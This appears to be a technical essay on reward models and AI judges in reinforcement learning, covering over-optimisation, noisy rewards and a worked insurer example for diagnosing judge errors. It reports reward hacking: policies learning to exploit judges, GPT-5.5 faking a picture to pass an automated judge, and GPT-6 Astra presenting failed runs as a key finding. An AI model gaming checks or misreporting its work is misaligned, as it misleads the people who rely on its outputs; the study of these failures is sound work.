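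The reward model made bad mistakes outside the categories it was trained on. It gave a score of 3.91 to an answer about dumping toxic chemicals unnoticed, because its training hadn't covered environmental damage. It gave −3.69 to an answer about military recruitment that insisted on informed consent. Its training transferred much worse than in Puri and Prakash's experiment, possibly because a 1-billion-parameter model from an older family has less knowledge to draw on than their 8-billion-parameter models.

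After reinforcement learning with the borrowed reward model, the policy scored 3.92 on a reference model trained on the full dataset, where lower scores are safer. Liu and colleagues then looked for outputs to which the policy gave a high probability but the reward model gave a low score, or the reverse. They relabelled these outputs with the reference model, retrained the reward model on them and ran reinforcement learning again. The score fell to −2.90, compared with −0.64 when they relabelled the same number of random outputs. With labels from GPT-4o instead, the scores were −3.53 for the selected outputs and −1.46 for the random ones.

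Data from the missing categories helped a great deal, and choosing that data by disagreement seems to have helped further, though the size of this second effect is doubtful. When the researchers used a looser definition of disagreement, they relabelled more outputs but got much worse results (1.59 for outputs chosen by disagreement and 2.27 for random ones). Labelling more random outputs shouldn't make a reward model worse, so chance probably affected these runs.

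### When noisy rewards still work

It might seem to follow that an inaccurate reward model always ruins training, but some policies improve even when the rewards are random. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, compared correct and random rewards on several tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Policy and task | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
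|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, invented operations | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step reasoning | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, invented operations | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |

Random rewards helped where the policy could already solve many of the problems if given several attempts, and mostly failed elsewhere. Qwen2.5 may have improved on the mathematics test questions because it had seen them in pretraining, but random rewards also helped both policies on the invented operations, where the researchers found no sign of such leakage. Training can apparently bring out an ability the policy already has, even when the reward carries little information. So a developer can't conclude that a reward model is good just because the policy improves on a familiar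 task.

The effect of reward errors also depends on their structure. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write short programs and corrupted the unit test results. For some prompts, chosen at random with probability p, they reversed every result for the whole group of outputs. The expected training signal is then (1 − 2p) times the true one, so at p = 0.2 it is 60% as strong but has the same direction. The policy ended within about 1 point of the score it reached without corruption at rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but did much worse from 40% upward. Flipping individual test results did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.854, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were flipped and 0.900 without noise.

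Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy started at 0.487 and reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These are single runs, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made. Still, a judge's errors are likely to be worse than random ones. If a judge consistently errs on one kind of output, the policy can learn to produce that kind of output. It can't learn to cause random errors, because nothing in an output predicts them.

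### Narrow and general judges under the same training

Either kind of reward model could plausibly hold up worse. A narrow one is trained on fewer kinds of output, so the policy may soon produce something unlike its training data. A general one is trained on more kinds, but it may reward style across all tasks, or miss the same errors as the policy if the two come from similar pretraining. Wang's runs give little support to the worry about shared errors, since the judge that held up best came from the policy's own model family, though it was also the most accurate judge at the start.

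*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports the closest comparison, using short-story writing as the task. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard and labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter judges on those labels and compared them with the same models without this training. During reinforcement learning, each judge repeatedly chose between two new stories by a 4-billion-parameter policy, which learned from the choices.

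The gold judge rated the resulting policies on the Elo scale used in chess. With judges that gave only a verdict, the policy peaked at 961 when trained with the task-trained judge and 476 with the general one, a gap at which the higher-rated policy would win about 94% of comparisons. With judges that reasoned first, the peaks were 803 and 542. The policy trained with the task-trained reasoning judge then became over-optimised. Between steps 320 and 460, that judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By step 460, the policy trained with the general reasoning judge was slightly ahead, although it had been well behind ten steps earlier.

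This comparison favours the narrow judges because their training labels came from the same gold judge that rated the policies. They had learned its criterion, which was what Reddit voters like in a story, while the general judges had to infer it. The ratings don't show that the narrow judges were harder to exploit. In one run with a narrow judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly.

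During reinforcement learning on mathematics, a general judge did better than a fine-tuned one, although the fine-tuned judge did better on a fixed test. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used learned judges to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and gave them the reference answer. One judge was a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another was the same model fine-tuned to check answers. On a fixed test of answers that the checker hadn't accepted, the fine-tuned judge recognised 62% of the correct ones and the general judge 49%. The fine-tuned judge was also slightly more likely to be right when it accepted an answer.

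The order reversed in reinforcement learning, where the general judge helped more than the fine-tuned one. Even at each run's best checkpoint, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks with the checker alone, 57.3% with the general judge added and 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge added. The policy had learned to produce wrong outputs that the fine-tuned judge accepted. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that on hard problems a smaller policy exploited this fine-tuned judge in all three runs and its untuned base model in one, but never exploited another fine-tuned judge.

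Fine-tuning alone does not make a judge exploitable. Huang and colleagues found judges that gave a verdict directly much harder to fool than judges that wrote out their reasoning first, and a training run with a direct judge showed no exploitation. In Raychev and colleagues' work, policies trained with verdict-only judges lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. Whether a judge reasons first and how it is trained may matter more for exploitability than how many tasks it covers.

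None of these experiments fully answers the original question. The fine-tuned mathematics judges are specialised for comparing answers with references, and the story judges score writing that has no correct answer. A direct test would train the same policy once with a task-specific reward model and once with a general one of the same size, both without reference answers, on a task where correctness can be measured. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so claims that either kind is safer under optimisation are mostly guesswork.

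### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal before Huang and colleagues did. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, they trained small T5 policies on the question-answering data that Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotated for specific errors. They saved reward models at many stages of training and used each one for reinforcement learning. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones.

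The result is weaker than the name suggests. The models that graded the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models in the experiment. The top policy could also have come first by luck, because the experiment compared so many reward models. But Raychev and colleagues found something similar with newer models. A judge saved after 250 training steps, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the same judge saved after 300 steps, with 82.3% accuracy.

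This may happen because accuracy is an average over a fixed set of outputs, and a reward model can gain the last few points from habits that suit that set but not the outputs a policy produces later. High accuracy is still worth aiming for, because large differences usually matter, even if small ones may not last through training. In Wang's runs, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were generally fooled less by the end.

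### Refreshing the reward model's data

If the policy drifts into outputs unlike the reward model's training data, the obvious remedy is to label some of those outputs and retrain the reward model. In *Targeting Misalignment*, for example, relabelling turned a poor reward model into a useful one.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried a version that needs no new labels. They paused the training of a GPT-2 policy with 345 million parameters and searched about 75,000 old comparisons for the 2,000 with answers most similar to the policy's current ones. They retrained the reward model on those, resumed training the policy, and repeated the process once. They tested four ways of measuring similarity, and the resulting policies won 53% to 59% of head-to-head comparisons against a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random examples.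 Against a policy whose reward model was trained on all 75,000, two versions won 55% and the other two won 41%. The version that did best in the first test lost the second, so the evidence is mixed. Reusing old comparisons also can't help with errors that don't appear in the old data.

A small task-specific reward model is the easiest to refresh, since retraining it takes little compute and the new labels all concern one task. With a prompted general judge, the developer would have to rewrite the instructions, add to the rubric or fine-tune the judge after all.

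### Preserving features and limiting drift

Another approach is to make the reward model less fragile before training starts. Fitting the new scoring layer of a scalar reward model can damage what the language model underneath has learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generating layer as well and train both together:

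loss = (1 − α) · (preference loss) + α · (text-generation loss)

In the simplest version, the second term trains the model to predict the text of the preferred answers, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 400,000 comparisons, this raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on familiar data and from 73.4% to 79.8% on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 40,000 comparisons, the gain on the unfamiliar test was 8.4 points, compared with 6.4 for the larger dataset. That suggests the method would suit narrow reward models, which often have little data, although the training data here were general. Yang and colleagues also report less over-optimisation in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

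Developers can also limit how far the policy drifts, as InstructGPT's penalty does, but the right limit depends on the judge. In two sets of Wang's runs, a 3-billion-parameter judge had lost 30% of its initial ability to reject wrong answers by the time the policy's KL divergence reached 5 to 7. A 7-billion-parameter judge had lost as much by 13 to 16, though the policies also differed in size. A limit of 10 would have stopped training too late for the smaller judge and earlier than necessary for the larger one.

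Too tight a limit also reduces the gains from training. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty with a verdict-only story judge. The weakest penalty gave the highest peak, 1,122 Elo points on the gold scale, while the strongest gave less than 400. The gold score kept improving as they loosened the penalty, so in that range the policy was still learning from the judge more than it was exploiting it.

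## How to tell whether a task needs its own reward data

The surest way to compare two reward models is to train the policy with each and measure the results, but that requires building both reward models and running training twice. A test that doesn't involve training the policy can show beforehand whether a general judge is good enough for a task and, if it isn't, what it lacks. The developer labels a sample of the policy's own outputs for correctness, scores the same outputs with the general judge, and works out what information would have prevented each of the judge's errors.

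### An insurer's assistant

Suppose a company sells home insurance and wants to train an assistant to answer customers' questions about it. ("Policy" still means the model in training, and "contract" means the insurance document.) The contract covers sudden water leaks up to 20,000 dollars, after a 250-dollar deductible. Some customers pay less and have an amendment at the back of the contract that lowers the limit to 5,000 dollars.

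A customer with this amendment asks about a burst washing machine hose, and the assistant replies, "Yes, we cover that, up to 20,000 dollars." A general judge might accept this wrong answer because it wasn't given the contract, in which case it lacks the item facts. Or it might have the contract but accept the answer because it matches the main clause, without checking for an amendment. In that case it lacks familiarity with the errors this assistant makes. For another customer, the 20,000 dollars might be right, but the company may want every such answer to mention the deductible. A judge that accepts an answer without the deductible lacks the criterion.

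The test has four steps:

1. The developer samples real customer questions and draws one answer to each from the current policy.
2. Claims specialists mark each answer right or wrong, with the contract and the customer's record open. Two specialists mark part of the sample independently, because any mistakes in the labels will look like mistakes by the judge.
3. The general judge scores every answer four times: with only the question and answer, with written instructions added, with the contract and record added, and with both.
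4. The developer compares the errors across the four versions.

Rerunning the judge is more reliable than guessing from its explanations what it lacked, because a written critique may not give the real cause of a verdict. The table shows invented results for 540 of the assistant's answers, of which 432 (80%) were correct.

| What the judge reads | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 151 | 72.0% |
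| The same, with instructions | 121 | 77.6% |
| The same, with contract and record | 89 | 83.5% |
| The same, with both | 38 | 93.0% |

Instructions alone remove 30 errors, and the documents alone remove 62. Together they remove 113, so for about 21 errors the judge needed both. (This assumes that neither addition causes new errors and that they don't fix the same ones.)

Of the 38 remaining errors, 26 are wrong answers that the judge accepted and 12 are correct answers that it rejected. The developer now gives the same input to a stronger judge, which gets 14 of the 38 right. In 18 of the other 24, the assistant missed the amendment, and the last six have nothing in common.

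| What the judge lacked | Evidence from the test | Cheapest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Instructions remove the error | Instructions or a rubric |
| Item facts | Documents remove the error | References, records or a search tool |
| Ability to work out the answer | A stronger judge removes the error | The stronger judge, if it is affordable |
| Familiarity with the policy's errors | One kind of error survives all of these | A warning in the rubric, then task-specific training data |

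The 18 missed amendments affect only 3.3% of the answers, but they matter more than 18 unrelated errors would, because reinforcement learning makes an error more common if the judge reliably accepts it. The developer should first try adding a line to the instructions, such as "check the amendments before accepting any limit". If the judge still misses them, there is a strong case for collecting training data. The six unrelated errors are a weak reason to collect it, because a few hundred labels would contain few examples of each.

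A criterion can also be hard to write down. If the specialists agree but no set of instructions reproduces their decisions, the judge will probably have to learn the rule from labels. If they disagree, the company has to settle on a rule before instructions or labels can work.

The developer also needs new answers to test any instructions written after reading the errors, because those instructions will tend to look better on these 540 answers than on others.

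### How many answers to label

For n randomly chosen answers and a true accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error m is about

m = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ), which gives n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

For an accuracy near 85% and a margin of 3 points, n is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0009, or about 540. A margin of 5 points requires about 200 answers, and a margin of 1 point requires about 4,900. If a specialist spends ten minutes on each answer, 540 answers take 90 hours.

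Comparisons between the four versions of the judge are more precise than this because all four score the same answers. Figures for a subset have a wider margin of error. For example, the insurer's best version accepts 26 of the 108 wrong answers, or 24%, with a margin of about 8 points. This rate matters a lot during reinforcement learning, so a developer may want more wrong answers in the sample. The developer can find them by looking for questions on which the policy gives conflicting answers, but a sample chosen this way no longer gives the overall accuracy directly.

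### Can the judge replace some of the labels?

The insurer also wants to know how often the assistant is right, and it has to measure this again whenever training changes the assistant. The judge can score thousands of unlabelled answers cheaply, but *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how many true labels this can save.

They consider methods that use a small labelled sample to correct the judge's bias. The simplest estimate is

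policy's accuracy ≈ (share of unlabelled answers the judge accepts) + (average of true score − judge's score on the labelled answers)

The insurer's best judge accepts 82.6% of the labelled answers, but only 80% are right, so it overestimates accuracy by 2.6 points. If it accepts 83% of another 10,000 answers, the corrected estimate of accuracy is 80.4%.

How much the extra verdicts help depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. With any number of unlabelled answers, n true labels can do the work of at most

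n / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the policy is right. The labels then do the work of at most twice as many, so the insurer would still need at least 270 instead of 540.

A judge can agree with the truth often without being informative. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help identify the wrong answers. A judge that accepts 850 of 900 correct answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones has the same 90% agreement. Its verdicts are somewhat informative, but their squared correlation with the truth (ρ²) is only about 0.20, so combining them with 540 labels gives an estimate only about as precise as 670 labels would give alone.

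The proof assumes that every score is either right or wrong, that the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones the developer cares about, and that the method's estimate is correct on average. It also treats the judge as a black box, so the method can't use the content of a question to predict when the judge will be wrong. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for graded scores, but only for the correction method above.

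The most important assumption is that the judge is no more accurate than the policy. This is realistic for a new leading model that no available judge can match, but a judge with a reference answer or the right documents has an easier task than the policy. The insurer's best judge agrees with the specialists 93% of the time, while the assistant is right 80% of the time. For that judge, ρ² is about 0.60, so 540 labels used with it are equivalent to about 1,330 without it. The version of the judge that reads only the question and answer agrees with the specialists 72% of the time, so the limit of two applies to it.

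In experiments on two benchmarks, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges scored the much weaker Llama-2-7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the policy, not on how good either is on its own.

The theorem is about measuring a policy. It does not set a minimum number of labels for training a judge, and it does not show how to measure the judge's accuracy without true labels.

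### Adapting a judge with 200 to 500 examples

If the test suggests that the task needs its own training data, the first batch can be small. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general 14-billion-parameter judge using a few hundred labelled pairs for each of four benchmarks.

The researchers trained the general judge, a small model, to imitate discussions among several large models with 260 billion parameters in total. The large models first judged pairs of chatbot answers independently. When their verdicts differed, each received the others' arguments and could change its verdict, and a final judge settled any remaining disagreements. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the verdict people had given, trained the small model to write such discussions by itself, and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

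To adapt this judge, they ran the same panel on labelled pairs from datasets related to each benchmark and again kept only the discussions that reached the right verdict. They then fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on 200 to 500 of these discussions, which took about five minutes per benchmark on eight GPUs.

| Benchmark | General judge | After adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.5% | 77.9% | 3.5 points |
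| RewardBench | 91.3% | 93.3% | 2.0 points |
| RM-Bench | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| PPE (human preferences and correctness) | 45.6% | 46.7% | 1.1 points |

These gains are modest. The 3.5-point gain on JudgeBench is about 22 of 620 pairs, and it falls to 1.6 points if a pair counts only when the judge gets it right in both orders. The four benchmarks also mix subjects, so the results don't show how much a single specialised domain would gain. Qian and colleagues report that 200 examples already helped and that more than 500 added little.

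The method probably suits the insurer's 18 missed amendments better than missing facts. Because the researchers discarded every pair the panel got wrong, the small judge could learn only from cases the large models could already solve. If the panel didn't have a customer's contract, its correct verdicts would be partly luck, and imitating them would teach the small judge little. A developer also needs access to the panel's models each time they adapt the judge to a new task.

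The 540 labels from the test are enough for a first attempt of this kind. If the insurer trains on 340 of them and keeps 200 for testing, it can measure an accuracy of 93% to within about 3.5 points. But the 340 training labels may not contain enough missed amendments. At the sample's rate, they would include about 11 that the judge wrongly accepts, so the specialists should probably look for more customers who have the amendment.

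### How developers divide the work

Large developers seldom choose one kind of reward for everything. A recent example is *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), in which Tencent's Yuanbao team describes how it trained an assistant that searches the web. The reward depends on the task:

| Task | Source of the reward | What the reward model had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, logic and science with one fixed answer | Exact match with the answer | No reward model |
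| Programming | Tests run on the program | No reward model |
| Mathematics, logic and science with answers in many forms | A reward model for each domain, which compares the output with a reference solution | Whether two answers mean the same |
| Web search | A Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences | What makes one response better than another |

This matches the order of remedies in the insurer's test fairly closely. The Yuanbao team uses a program to check answers wherever a program can, and a trained model to compare responses with a reference answer where the wording varies. It uses preference labels only for search, where a good response can take many forms and no single reference answer is enough to judge it. So although the team trains reward models for particular domains, most of them don't need enough subject knowledge to solve the problems themselves. Su, Yu and colleagues'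 7-billion-parameter judge compared answers across dozens of subjects, which suggests that a single comparison model might have been enough, but the Yuanbao team reports no test of that.

The search reward is the most vulnerable to the problems of preference labels, because people comparing two search responses may not check every source.

Developers differ most on tasks that have neither a program to check responses nor a reference answer. The Yuanbao team trained a preference model for its search task, whereas DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced such models with a general judge that reads rubrics. Both systems date from 2026, so developers haven't settled on one approach. The rubric-guided judge is easier to adapt to a new task, while the preference model can learn qualities of good search responses that nobody has managed to write down.

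### What stronger judges change

Stronger judges make some task data unnecessary. In the insurer's test, switching to a stronger judge eliminated 14 of the last 38 errors without new labels, and next year's model might account for contract amendments without being prompted. The insurer will still have to supply each customer's contract, because the model can't otherwise determine whether that customer has an amendment.

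It is harder to tell whether a strong judge can be trusted to apply the criterion to open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A model may still recognise good work that it can't produce, but if a judge preferred its own output to better human work, it would mislabel the pairs that could teach a policy to improve.

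This bias, known as self-preference, may not shrink as models become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found no less self-preference in more capable models, and in some cases more. The cause is less clear. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that in earlier studies the bias remained after researchers accounted for real differences in quality, but that a model might consider a certain style good and therefore both write in it and reward it.

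In reinforcement learning, a judge that adds half a point to everything its own model family writes does no harm when all the outputs it compares come from one policy, because GRPO subtracts the average score for the prompt. The bias does harm when the judge compares the policy's output with a human reference, or when it accepts a mistake because it would have made the same one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake of that sort from an earlier round of the Epoch tests. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for an experiment too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge prone to the same mistake would probably reward that report.

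In the same round, Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. A model may recognise a good chart more easily than it can draw one, but the result suggests that adding examples to a prompt won't always convey an unwritten criterion, even to a very strong model. In such cases, labelled training data may be worth collecting. The Epoch results come from open-ended professional work, so they are much weaker evidence about a judge that only has to check a payment limit against a contract.

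A judge that passes the test can also fail later, when the policy improves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for freelance projects such as 3D models and floor plans. Its developers set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted about as much work by four earlier models as people did, roughly 3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

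| Policy | Work that people accepted | Work that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but its threshold no longer meant the same thing. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, and catching this required opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. The judge was a leading model with access to the right software, but it couldn't use that software reliably. More labels on finished pictures wouldn't have given it the information in the 3D file.

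The insurer should therefore repeat its test during training, using answers from the current version of the model it is training. About 200 new labels are enough to detect a large change in the judge's accuracy. One easy-to-check sign that it is time to collect them is that answers are getting longer but no more of them are correct.
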